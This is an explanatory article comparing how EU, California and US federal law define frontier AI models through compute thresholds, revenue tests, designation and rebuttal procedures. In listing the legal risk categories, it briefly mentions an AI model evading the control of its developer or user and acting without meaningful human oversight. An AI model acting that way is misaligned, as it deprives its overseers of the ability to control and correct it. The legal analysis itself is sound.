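# How National Laws Define Frontier AI Models, and Whether the Definitions Can Be Reconciled

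## What a legal definition of a frontier model has to settle

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Since 2023, several governments have attached duties to these models, such as publishing a safety plan or reporting serious incidents. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, from the Institute for Law & AI, gives the usual reason for singling them out: their abilities are hard to predict before training, and some may not be discovered immediately afterwards. But a developer cannot tell from the word "frontier" alone whether a law covers a particular model, and may therefore overcomply from caution or break the law by mistake.

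The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. California and New York set their threshold ten times higher, at 10^26, and impose the heavier duties only on developers that also meet a revenue test. Britain has no statutory definition, and China's filing system applies to AI services offered to the public.

### Training compute and what it stands in for

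A model consists largely of many numbers, called parameters, which a computer adjusts as it processes training data. Developers build the most capable models in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns from a very large and varied body of text and other material. In post-training, the developer refines the model, for instance with further examples (fine-tuning) or by rewarding good answers (reinforcement learning). US state laws use the term "foundation model" for a model trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. One foundation model can be used in a chatbot, a coding assistant and a search engine, so a rule about any one of those products covers only part of what the model does.

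Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. It is easily confused with a computer's speed, which is measured in operations per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100, an AI chip that can perform 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at that rate. At the same rate, 20,000 of these chips would take about half a year to perform 10^26 operations.

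Lawmakers care about risk, but compute is linked to risk only through several steps. More compute tends to lower a model's loss, a measure of its errors on data. Researchers have measured this relationship and call it a scaling law. Lower loss tends to go with better performance on useful tasks. A model that performs better can do more harm if misused, and more people will come to rely on it. Heim and Koessler favor compute thresholds but concede that each of these links is loose and that compute is a "very crude proxy for risk."

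The main advantage of a compute threshold is that regulators can apply it before a model is trained. A big training run ties up tens of thousands of chips and costs millions of dollars, so developers plan it carefully and can estimate the total number of operations before they begin. Evaluators can test capability only once a trained model exists, which is too late for a regulator who wants a company to guard its model against theft during training.

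A compute threshold has other advantages. A cloud provider can check how much compute a customer has used without seeing the model's design or data. CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from a research center at Georgetown University, points out that a high threshold automatically exempts smaller developers, who cannot afford to cross it. Heim and Koessler estimated that a run of 10^26 operations would cost about $70 million at 2024 prices, counting only chip rental for the final run and assuming a low rate. The Institute for Law & AI estimated more than $100 million. According to *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025), as long as sheer scale drove progress, officials could track scarce chips and energy to see which companies were pulling ahead. Critics reply that training compute no longer predicts capability as well as it did.

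Distillation complicates definitions based on training compute. A developer trains a small model on the outputs of a stronger one, and the small model picks up much of the stronger one's behavior with a fraction of the compute. Maldonado, in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, lists distillation among several techniques that let developers reach high capability without a large training run of their own. If the strong model took 2 × 10^26 operations to train and the small one took 10^24, a threshold of 10^26 would cover only the strong model, even if the two performed almost equally well on the tasks that worried lawmakers.

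### How 10^26 entered the law

The figure comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023. The text in the Federal Register (2023) contains two tests. One describes a "dual-use foundation model" in words. The model must be broadly applicable, have at least tens of billions of parameters, and perform well, or be easy to modify to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security. Examples include helping non-experts make biological weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks and evading human control. A model fits the description even if its developer has added safeguards against such uses.

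A company could not calculate whether its model met that description. For the order's reporting duties, Biden therefore told the Commerce Department to write technical conditions and update them regularly. Until it did, the duties covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Companies had to tell the government about their training plans, how they protected the finished model, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behavior.

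The order's threshold of 10^26 operations was a guess about the next generation of models. The Institute for Law & AI explains that the most capable models at the time had been trained with 5 × 10^25 operations or fewer, so a model at the threshold would be beyond what anyone had experience with. Research had not identified 10^26 as a point at which models become dangerous.

President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, as the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) records. According to Maldonado, the first model to pass 10^26, xAI's Grok 3, came out the following month. But California legislators had already put the 10^26 threshold into SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS that runs through June 2026, finds that the threshold is still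 the reference point for most state bills.

### Five choices

Besides setting a threshold, lawmakers defining a frontier model have to settle what they regulate, what they measure, whether the developer's size counts, which action makes the law apply, and who decides doubtful cases.

A legal definition has to settle what the law regulates, which is usually a model, a service built on it, or the company behind both. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues for regulating the company. It points out that some dangers do not arise from the properties of any model, such as when a company guards a valuable algorithm badly or fails to vet an employee who then sabotages its systems. The set of leading companies also changes more slowly than the set of leading models. The paper's sample clause would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced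 AI research in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. A law can also combine approaches by using a model to identify the company and then regulating the company's conduct as a whole.

**What it measures.** Lawmakers can define a frontier model by its training compute, its performance on tests, the risk it poses, or its number of users. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) treats compute as the weakest indicator of risk and capability as a somewhat better one, but compute is much easier to measure, and the paper recommends a different use for each. When a law combines measures, the way it joins them affects which models it covers. The May 2024 version of SB 1047 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations *or* likely to perform as well as a model trained at that level in 2024. The final version covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations *and*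 costing more than $100 million in compute. The Institute for Law & AI notes that the earlier wording guarded against missing capable models trained with little compute, while the later wording guarded against covering cheap models as the price of compute fell.

Lawmakers who agree to measure training compute may still disagree about how to count it. They have to decide whether repeated work counts twice when a failed training run is restarted from an earlier checkpoint, and whether to include the compute used to generate artificial training data. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training compute, partly because fine-tuning usually added about 1% to it. A year later, Ball and Ramakrishnan reported industry estimates that post-training took 10 to 20% of total compute. They warn that states with nearly identical thresholds could count compute differently, so that a model is covered in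 one state but not in another.

A legal definition has to settle whether the developer's size matters. A test of revenue or spending spares start-ups and lets a regulator concentrate on a few well-funded firms. It also means that a small company and a very large one could train identical models and owe different duties. That difference is defensible if the aim is to match the burden to the developer's means, but harder to defend if the danger comes from the model itself.

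**Which act triggers the duties.** Duties can begin when a company trains a model, releases it, or offers a service to the public. The 2023 order applied even earlier, to companies "demonstrating an intent to develop" a covered model. The trigger limits which measure a law can use, because a capability test comes too late to govern training, although it can govern release. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer that uses a powerful model internally to make money on the financial markets, which a law triggered by release would not cover.

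**Who decides.** In clear cases, a developer can calculate whether its model is covered. For other cases, legislators may let a regulator designate models, let the developer contest a classification, or leave disputes to the courts. Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026 relies heavily on officials. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), it leaves the term "covered frontier model" undefined and directs agencies to develop a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities within 60 days. The National Security Agency then determines which models qualify, Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports. Companies take part voluntarily. Under the 2023 stopgap, a developer could determine for itself whether its model was covered, but it cannot do so with a classified benchmark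 unless officials share it.

Lawmakers also have to decide who will keep the definition current. US export controls of the 1990s defined a supercomputer by the number of operations it could perform per second. Ordinary computers kept passing the threshold, so the Clinton administration had to revise it repeatedly, and the unit itself eventually became useless. An agency can usually amend a definition faster than a legislature can. But American agencies have had less freedom to do so since 2024, when the Supreme Court, in *Loper Bright*, ended the practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Institute for Law & AI advises Congress to grant any power to define "frontier model" explicitly.

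### Whether different definitions prevent cooperation

Governments with separate laws can work together in several ways. They can harmonize their laws by adopting a common definition. California, New York and Illinois have come close to this without a treaty. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) describes their three laws as sharing scope, definitions and core obligations. Under mutual recognition, each government keeps its own rules and accepts compliance or assessments under the other's. Under an equivalence clause, one government accepts compliance with a foreign law as compliance with its own, even if the foreign government does not do the same.

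According to one argument, divergent definitions obstruct cooperation because states cannot share duties, inspections or incident reports about a class of models that they define differently. For example, a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations is above the EU's threshold but below California's. Its developer must assess the model's systemic risks and report serious incidents in Europe, unless it persuades the European Commission otherwise. California's frontier law requires no corresponding assessment or report for this model, so under a mutual recognition agreement the EU would have no Californian paperwork to recognize.

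A CSIS comparison of nine frameworks, six of them US state bills, gives the argument some support. It finds broad agreement that developers should adopt a safety framework, publish it, and assess and reduce risks. The frameworks differ on which models, operators and harms they cover, and CSIS notes that such details have often held up legislation. This is evidence that these differences make laws harder to pass, but it does not establish that governments that already have laws cannot cooperate under them.

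On a rival view, definitions differ because policies differ, and aligning the words would change little. This could be so because the threshold depends on earlier choices about policy. Heim and Koessler's process for designing such a rule starts with the risks to be countered and the models that could pose them, then moves to a metric, a threshold and finally a set of requirements. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom commissioned after his veto, likewise starts from the principle that a regulation's purpose should determine how its thresholds are set. The US state bills that CSIS examined concentrate on mass death and very large financial loss, whereas the EU also counts violations of fundamental rights and environmental harm. Even if the EU and California adopted the same threshold, they would still be asking developers to look for different risks.

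But the history of the thresholds does not fit this view well. State legislators took 10^26 from a federal order that imposed different duties, and Maldonado sees no strong technical basis for the current definitions. Heim and Koessler also hold that, other things being equal, stricter requirements call for a higher threshold. Yet the EU, as *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* notes, combined more extensive requirements with a lower threshold than the US order's. Perhaps that reflects a more cautious policy, which would be consistent with the rival view. But where legislators merely borrowed a number, they could change it without giving up anything they wanted from the law, which is not true of the list of harms.

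## The European Union: general-purpose models with systemic risk

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force on August 1, 2024, uses a threshold of 10^25 operations to help identify general-purpose models with systemic risk. A developer whose model exceeds the threshold can argue that the model does not belong in this class, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, can put a model in the class even if it falls below the threshold. The Act regulates many uses of AI, but one chapter covers general-purpose models themselves, and only the Commission enforces that chapter, through its AI Office.

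The chapter has two tiers of obligations. Every company that puts a general-purpose AI model on the EU market must keep technical documentation, inform the businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. If the model has systemic risk, the company must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Developers of open-source models are exempt from some of the documentation requirements, unless the model has systemic risk. The Act calls the responsible company the "provider," which is usually the developer.

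Much of the detail comes from the *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*, which the European Commission issued on July 18, 2025. The guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, so a provider that reads the Act differently has to be ready to defend its reading in court.

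### What counts as a general-purpose model

Article 3(63) of the Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality," can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can form part of a variety of other systems or applications. The definition excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release.

A developer cannot calculate whether its model displays significant generality, and the Commission concluded that a precise list of tasks was not feasible. It therefore adopted an indicative criterion, under which a model is probably general-purpose if its training compute exceeds 10^23 operations and it can generate language (as text or speech), or images or video from a text prompt. The Commission emphasized language because a model can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason.

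The Commission based the figure of 10^23 on a recital, one of the explanatory passages in the Act's preamble, which treats models with at least a billion parameters and a large amount of training data as general. It looked at eight models of roughly that size and estimated the compute used to train each. Its consultation draft had proposed a threshold ten times lower, as Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* notes. The Commission raised it after deciding that some of its earlier examples, which universities and non-profits had trained purely for research, did not represent the models that the Act should cover. Many models still met the higher threshold. According to The Stack, the research organization Epoch AI had by July 2025 identified at least 201 models that used this much compute and another 126 that possibly did.

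When the criterion and the definition give different results, the definition prevails. One of the Commission's examples is a model trained only to transcribe speech, using 10^24 operations. It meets the criterion because it produces text, but it is not general-purpose because it performs only a narrow set of tasks. A model trained with fewer than 10^23 operations is still general-purpose if, exceptionally, it can do a wide range of things well.

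### Two routes into the upper tier

The official text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page classifies a general-purpose model as having systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities" or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models," so whether a model has them depends on how it compares with other models. Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as a risk specific to these capabilities. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the model's reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread widely through the products built on the model. Neither definition names a dangerous ability, such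 as helping someone make a weapon.

Article 51 presumes that a model meets the first condition, having high-impact capabilities, if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations. Recital 111 describes training compute as one of the relevant approximations of capability at the time the Act took effect, and calls for benchmarks to supplement the threshold. It does not explain why the threshold is 10^25.

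Under the wording of Article 51, a model trained with less than 10^25 floating-point operations would also qualify if tests showed that it matched the most advanced models. But in its answers to companies' questions, as they stood in April 2026, the Commission wrote that it does not expect providers of models below that threshold to notify it or meet the safety duties unless it has designated the model. In practice, therefore, a highly capable model trained with little compute is covered only if the Commission designates it.

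The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after a formal alert from the Act's scientific panel. Annex XIII lists what it must take into account. The text in Prighter's *Annex XIII* and the summary in Recital 111 together give these criteria:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data, measured for example in tokens (the short pieces into which developers split text)
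- the compute used for training, or an indication of it from the cost, time or energy that training required
- the kinds of input and output that the model handles
- its level of autonomy and its scalability
- the tools it has access to
- the number of business users and end users

The last criterion has no counterpart in the compute presumption. Because Article 51 refers to equivalent capabilities *or* impact, the Commission could apparently designate a model that is somewhat less capable than the best if a great many businesses depend on it. The Commission has also told companies that autonomy and tool use can be decisive. This matters for AI agents, which carry out actions as well as answer questions.

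A provider can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation once six months have passed since the decision, if it gives detailed reasons that have arisen since then. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again.

### Notification and rebuttal

The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a provider to notify the Commission of a model above the threshold without delay, and at most two weeks after the model crosses it or the provider learns that it will. The Commission expects providers to estimate total training compute before pre-training begins. If the estimate is above 10^25, the notification is due within two weeks, possibly months before the model is finished. If the estimate is lower, the provider has to keep tracking the total throughout development, because later training can push it over the threshold.

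The notification gives the compute to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25, and describes how the provider estimated it. If a provider fails to notify, the Commission can designate the model anyway and fine the provider.

Together with the notification, the provider may argue that its model is an exception and presents no systemic risk. The presumption puts the burden of proof on the provider, and the Commission sets a high standard, asking for arguments "manifestly calling into question this presumption." It wants benchmark results, or forecasts if training is unfinished, and strongly advises providers to add details of the model's design, data, training techniques and expected tools. It also considers how far the compute exceeds the threshold, so a provider whose model used 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP starts with a better case than one whose model used 10^26.

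Filing these arguments does not suspend the provider's duties. If the Commission accepts them, the duties end on the day it informs the provider. Before rejecting them, the Commission must send the provider a draft decision, hear its views and give it access to the file. Even after an acceptance, the provider must notify again if the facts change substantially or its information turns out to be misleading, and the Commission can still designate the model later.

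A provider might also argue that its safeguards, such as blocking dangerous requests or admitting only vetted users, make the model safe. The Commission does not accept existing or planned safeguards as a reason to remove a model from the class. In its view, the model still poses systemic risks that the provider must continue to assess and reduce, and the safeguards count toward meeting that duty. If planned safeguards were enough to leave the class, a provider could escape the legal duty to maintain a safeguard by promising to have one.

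The main argument left to providers is that their model is not among the most advanced. Because the Act ties systemic risk to high-impact capabilities, a provider that proves this has also shown that the model presents no systemic risk. In principle, a provider could concede that its model is among the most advanced and still claim that it presents no systemic risk because of some other characteristic. The Commission allows for this but gives no example.

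### A moving standard and a fixed number

The Commission expects the level of capability that counts as "most advanced" to change as models improve and risks evolve, and it compares a model with the others that exist at the time of notification. A model that would have been among the best in 2024 might therefore fail to qualify if a developer trained it today.

The threshold, by contrast, stays at 10^25 until the Commission changes it through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. Article 51 requires the Commission to do so when necessary to reflect the state of the art. As the leading developers use more compute, other developers will pass 10^25 with models that are far behind the frontier. These developers must notify the Commission, then either accept the upper-tier duties or try to rebut the presumption.

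Better algorithms cause the opposite problem, because they let developers reach high capability with less compute. Raising the threshold would exclude some efficient, capable models along with the mediocre ones, while lowering it would catch more efficient models but also many mediocre ones. Benchmarks could separate capable models from mediocre ones better than any single amount of compute, and Article 51 lets the Commission add them by delegated act. It does not appear to have done so by late 2026. The EU also left the threshold at 10^25 when it amended the Act that summer through the Digital Omnibus package. The official text displayed in November 2026 includes those amendments and marks no change to Article 51.

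Another weakness of a relative standard is that a model can fall below it when a competitor releases something better, even if the older model can still help an amateur carry out a cyberattack. The procedure partly reduces this problem, since a model does not leave the class merely because it has aged. Article 52 gives the right to request reassessment to providers of designated models, but not to providers of models that entered the class through the presumption. However, the Commission has said it may consider new information after a notification and may set conditions for a future reassessment, so an older model could perhaps leave the class that way.

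### How to count training compute

The Commission counts compute differently in the two tiers. For the 10^23 threshold, developers count only the operations that directly contribute to updating the model's parameters. For the 10^25 threshold, they count the cumulative total, which generally includes all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities.

| Activity | Does it count toward 10^25? |
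|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Yes |
| Generating synthetic training data that is not publicly accessible | Yes, including samples that the developer discards |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Earlier training of a model whose parameters the developer merges into the new one or uses as its starting point | Yes |
| Training the parent model in distillation | No |
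| Training auxiliary models, such as those that score answers during reinforcement learning | No |
| Evaluations and red-teaming | No |
| Exploratory research that helps only through what the researchers learn | No |

Synthetic data is training material generated by a model. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts, because the developer could not have selected the 10 without the rest. The compute for a failed experiment does not count if the developer discards the results. In practice, it may be hard to tell whether unused samples were part of a selection or a failed experiment.

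The treatment of distillation matters more. If one company trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and another uses 10^24 to distill a smaller model from it, the second company adds the compute used to generate the large model's outputs, unless those outputs are public, but not the compute used to train the large model. The small model would need another 9 × 10^24 operations before the presumption applied, so it would normally be classed as having systemic risk only if the EU designated it.

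The result may differ if the same company makes both models. The Commission treats everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run, before or after release, as a single model. It chose this broad approach partly because techniques such as distillation make it hard to say where one model ends and another begins. The guidelines do not make clear whether a small model with newly trained parameters counts as the same model as its parent.

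The single-model rule also affects deadlines. Providers have until August 2, 2027 to bring models that were on the EU market before August 2, 2025 into compliance. A later release marketed as a new model may legally count as one of these older models, and so get the same deadline, if both come from the same pre-training run. Outsiders may be unable to tell which releases qualify, because that can depend on unpublished details of the training.

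Developers can choose how to estimate the total. One method starts from the hardware and multiplies the number of chips, the time in seconds, the peak speed of each chip and the average share of that speed actually used. The other starts from the model's design. For large language models of the common type called dense transformers, the Commission gives the approximation

C ≈ 6PD

where C is the training compute, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The factor of 6 arises because training takes roughly two operations per parameter to process each token and another four to work out how the parameters should change. One of the Commission's reference models has 3.8 billion parameters and learned from 3.3 trillion tokens, which gives

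6 × (3.8 × 10^9) × (3.3 × 10^12) ≈ 7.5 × 10^22.

That is below the lower tier's threshold, even though the model has well over a billion parameters. Another reference model has only 600 million parameters but was trained on 36 trillion tokens, which puts it above the threshold at 1.3 × 10^23. By the same formula, a model with 100 billion parameters would reach 10^25 after about 17 trillion tokens. Since the formula covers only training, the developer has to add any compute used to generate private synthetic data.

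The Commission accepts estimates that are, in the provider's best judgment, accurate to within 30%. A provider could therefore report 8 × 10^24 in good faith when the true figure was slightly above 10^25. The provider must document its method, assumptions and uncertainties, so the Commission can check how it arrived at a figure just under the threshold.

### Placing a model on the EU market

The duties fall on companies that place a model on the EU market, wherever they are based. A company places a model on the market when it first supplies it for distribution or use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, even free of charge. The European Commission's examples include supplying a model through a programming interface, a download, a cloud service, a chatbot on a website or a mobile app. Before placing a model on the market, companies based outside the EU must appoint a representative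 inside it, unless they qualify for the open-source exemption.

A developer can also become a provider through its customers. Suppose an American company supplies a model to a Canadian company, which builds it into a product and sells the product in France. The American company is the provider of the model, unless it has clearly and unequivocally excluded distribution and use in the EU. If it has, the Canadian company takes on the provider's duties.

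According to the Commission, purely internal use can also count as placing a model on the market, at least when the model is essential for providing a product or service to others in the EU or affects the rights of people there. A bank that built its own model to decide on loans could be covered even if it never released the model. Ball and Ramakrishnan's hypothetical developer, which uses a powerful model to trade on its own account, probably would not be covered, although the words "at least" allow the Commission to decide otherwise. The Act excludes models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research and development.

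The Act's reach is less clear when an AI company keeps its strongest model in-house and uses it to write software for its products. The Commission insists on deciding case by case whether the model is then "essential" to those products. If the model is not essential and affects nobody's rights, its capabilities alone do not bring it under the Act, even if it was trained with 10^26 operations. The early notification duty does not change this, because the Commission describes it as applying to models that a company trains with a view to placing them on the market.

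### When a modifier becomes the provider

The Commission considers a company that fine-tunes another company's model to be the provider of the modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. An indicative criterion for such a change is that the modification used more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

This one-third threshold is well above ordinary practice. Even developers' own post-training falls below it, according to the estimates Ball and Ramakrishnan reported. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach it and presents the rule as forward-looking.

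The Commission made the limit relative because the same modification takes more compute on a large model than on a small one. A company that modifies a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations can use about 6.7 × 10^25 before it reaches the limit of one third, which is more than six times the 10^25 that creates a presumption of systemic risk for a new model. If the company does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it, the Commission sets the limit at a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24, which is 20 times lower for the same model.

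Compute is also a poor guide to whether a modification is dangerous, because a company can remove a model's safeguards with a tiny fraction of the original compute. Removing them might meet the underlying test of a significant change in systemic risk, even though it would not meet the one-third criterion.

In the lower tier, a modifier that becomes a provider has to document only its own changes and the data it used. In the upper tier, the modified model is presumed, like the original, to have high-impact capabilities, and the modifier must notify the Commission and meet the safety duties for it.

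### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties have applied since August 2, 2025, but the Commission has been able to enforce them only since August 2, 2026. It can now demand information, evaluate models itself, order a provider to reduce risks or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Its capacity is modest relative to these powers. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the evaluation unit had 36 staff as the powers took effect.

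The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information that month. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, gives the date as August 24, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as August 29. One set of requests concerned safety, security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had neither published detailed summaries of their training content nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can then evaluate a model, require corrections and, in serious cases, restrict its availability in the EU.

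Mätzler adds that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about the additional duties they face. The AI Office must therefore have at least a provisional view of which companies provide such models. The Office has not named the recipients, although Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the world's most advanced models.

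Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, subject to the protection of trade secrets. The Commission does not appear to have published a list or announced any designation by late 2026. The article does not require it to publish notifications or its decisions on rebuttals, so a provider could have rebutted the presumption without the public knowing. Until the list appears, people outside the Commission have to rely on what developers disclose and on estimates of training compute to work out which models the EU covers.

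## California: a compute threshold and a revenue test

California's frontier law, SB 53, classifies developers by the compute they used to train a model and the revenue of their corporate group. Governor Newsom signed the law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on September 29, 2025, a year after he vetoed SB 1047. Unlike the EU's rules, it has no designation or rebuttal process, so no California agency can extend the law to a capable model trained with less compute than the threshold, and a developer above the threshold cannot avoid coverage by showing that its model is not very capable.

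### From foundation model to frontier developer

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) puts its definitions in Section 22757.11 of the state's Business and Professions Code, and most of them build on one another. To count as a foundation model, a model must be trained on broad data, produce general output and be adaptable to many tasks. A model trained only on protein sequences would probably not qualify, however much compute it used. SB 53 also has no counterpart to the lower threshold that Biden's 2023 order set for biological models.

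A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations." Because the definition counts both integer operations (arithmetic on whole numbers) and floating-point operations, a developer cannot stay below the threshold by switching from one to the other. The figure is a total for all of training, though *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill for a July 16 hearing, mistakenly describes it as operations per second.

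The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier foundation model. If a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the model is over the threshold.

The act has no rules on synthetic data, discarded runs or distillation, all of which the European Commission's guidelines address. It also gives no agency the power to settle these points by regulation, so developers must rely on their own reading until a court rules. On an ordinary reading, a small model distilled from a frontier model is a separate model with its own, much lower compute total.

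A frontier developer is a person who has trained a frontier model or started to train one. The person must also have used, or intend to use, enough compute to cross the threshold. Because intention is enough, a company that plans a run of 2 × 10^26 operations becomes a frontier developer when training begins, before it reaches 10^26. The definitions do not mention where the developer is based or where it offers the model.

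### Companies that modify another company's model

The requirement that the person's own compute cross the threshold matters most to companies that fine-tune other companies' models. Suppose one company trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and another fine-tunes it with 10^24. The result is a frontier model, because the count includes both companies' compute. But the second company has used only a hundredth of the required compute, so it is not a frontier developer and has no duties under SB 53, even if its fine-tuning removed the model's safeguards.

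The wording also leaves a gap when unrelated companies train the same model. If one company trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and another adds 4 × 10^25, the total is 1.2 × 10^26. The result appears to be a frontier model, but the duties all fall on frontier developers, and neither company has used enough compute to be one. In the EU, the first company's model would be presumed to have high-impact capabilities, and the second company would probably become the provider of the modified version because it used more than a third of the original compute.

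The law is less clear about whether the original developer remains responsible for a model after someone else has changed it. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations asked legislators to exclude models that unaffiliated parties had substantially modified. The enacted text has no such exclusion. It requires a frontier developer to report serious incidents involving "its frontier models" but doesn't specify whether those include versions modified by another company.

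### Whose revenue counts

A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. An affiliate is a person that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or is under common control with it, directly or through intermediaries. The revenue need not come from AI products or from sales in California. A supermarket chain with $20 billion in sales would be a large frontier developer if it started training a frontier model, even if it had never sold an AI product.

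By contrast, a laboratory that raised $5 billion from investors but earned only $200 million last year stays in the lower tier, because investment is not revenue. Its investors' own revenue counts only if they control the laboratory, and the act does not define control. Ball and Ramakrishnan's test of research spending could cover such a laboratory.

The revenue test also applies with a delay. A company whose revenue first passes $500 million in 2026 becomes a large frontier developer in 2027, and it loses that status if its revenue later falls to $500 million or less. The $500 million figure is not adjusted for inflation.

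### What each tier owes

Developers in the lower tier mainly have to publish basic facts and report incidents, while those in the upper tier must also explain how they manage risk. According to the National Law Review, these obligations are already in effect.

| Duty or liability | Frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts when deploying a new or substantially modified frontier model, such as its intended uses and restrictions | Yes | Yes |
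| Report critical safety incidents within 15 days | Yes | Yes |
| Avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
| Refrain from retaliating against whistleblowers who assess or manage safety risks | Yes | Yes |
| Publish and follow a frontier AI framework, and review it every year | No | Yes |
| Publish summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments when deploying a model | No | Yes |
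| Send the state summaries of risk assessments for internal use, normally every three months | No | Yes |
| Give employees an anonymous internal channel for safety concerns | No | Yes |
| Civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation | No | Yes |

The frontier AI framework describes how the developer assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, protects unreleased models against theft, uses outside evaluators and responds to incidents. The act does not set a safety standard for models, but a developer can be fined for not following its own framework.

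The tiers differ in penalties as well as duties, as the last row of the table shows. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes penalties of up to $1 million without distinguishing between the tiers. But the full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) provides for civil penalties only against large frontier developers. A smaller frontier developer that fails to publish its report or conceals an incident breaks the law but faces no penalty under that provision. Whistleblowers can still sue it for retaliation, and a court can award them attorney's fees.

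Most of the publication duties begin when a company deploys a model, which means making it available to a third party for purposes other than developing or evaluating it. Large frontier developers' frameworks must also cover internal use of models, including those they keep in-house. California would therefore require Ball and Ramakrishnan's hypothetical developer, which uses its own model to trade, to publish a framework if its group's revenue exceeded $500 million. EU law probably would not cover that developer.

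### Catastrophic risk

The definition of catastrophic risk does not affect which models SB 53 covers, but it limits what their developers have to look for. It refers to a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

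- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or acts in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

The statute requires both the scale of harm and one of the kinds of conduct, although the Future of Privacy Forum lists them as alternatives. A model that helped thousands of fraudsters steal $2 billion in separate small thefts would not meet the definition, because there would be no single incident. A cyberattack that a human hacker closely directed would not meet it either, however much the model contributed, unless the model also evaded control or helped with a weapon.

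The act also excludes risks from information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. It excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property loss.

Legislators changed this definition considerably before passing the bill. The July 8, 2025 version set the threshold for harm at more than 100 people and included any "scheme, or course of conduct" as well as a single incident. It also covered models that merely assisted in a cyberattack. The final text lowers that threshold but is narrower in most other respects. It is also much narrower than the EU's concept of systemic risk.

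The act's whistleblower protections use a second definition of catastrophic risk, which refers to foundation models instead of frontier models. They can therefore protect an employee of a frontier developer who reports a grave danger from one of the company's smaller models, even though the company does not have to publish a transparency report for that model.

### How legislators arrived at $500 million

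The July 8 version of the bill had no revenue test. Its duties applied to any "large developer," defined as anyone who had trained, or begun to train, at least one foundation model with more than 10^26 operations. The duties covered the developer's foundation models in general, including smaller ones, although the developer could leave some out if it explained why in its published safety protocol. Under the enacted law, most duties concern only frontier models. A large developer that distills a small model from its flagship does not have to assess the small one, whereas under the July 8 text it would have had to assess that model or justify excluding it.

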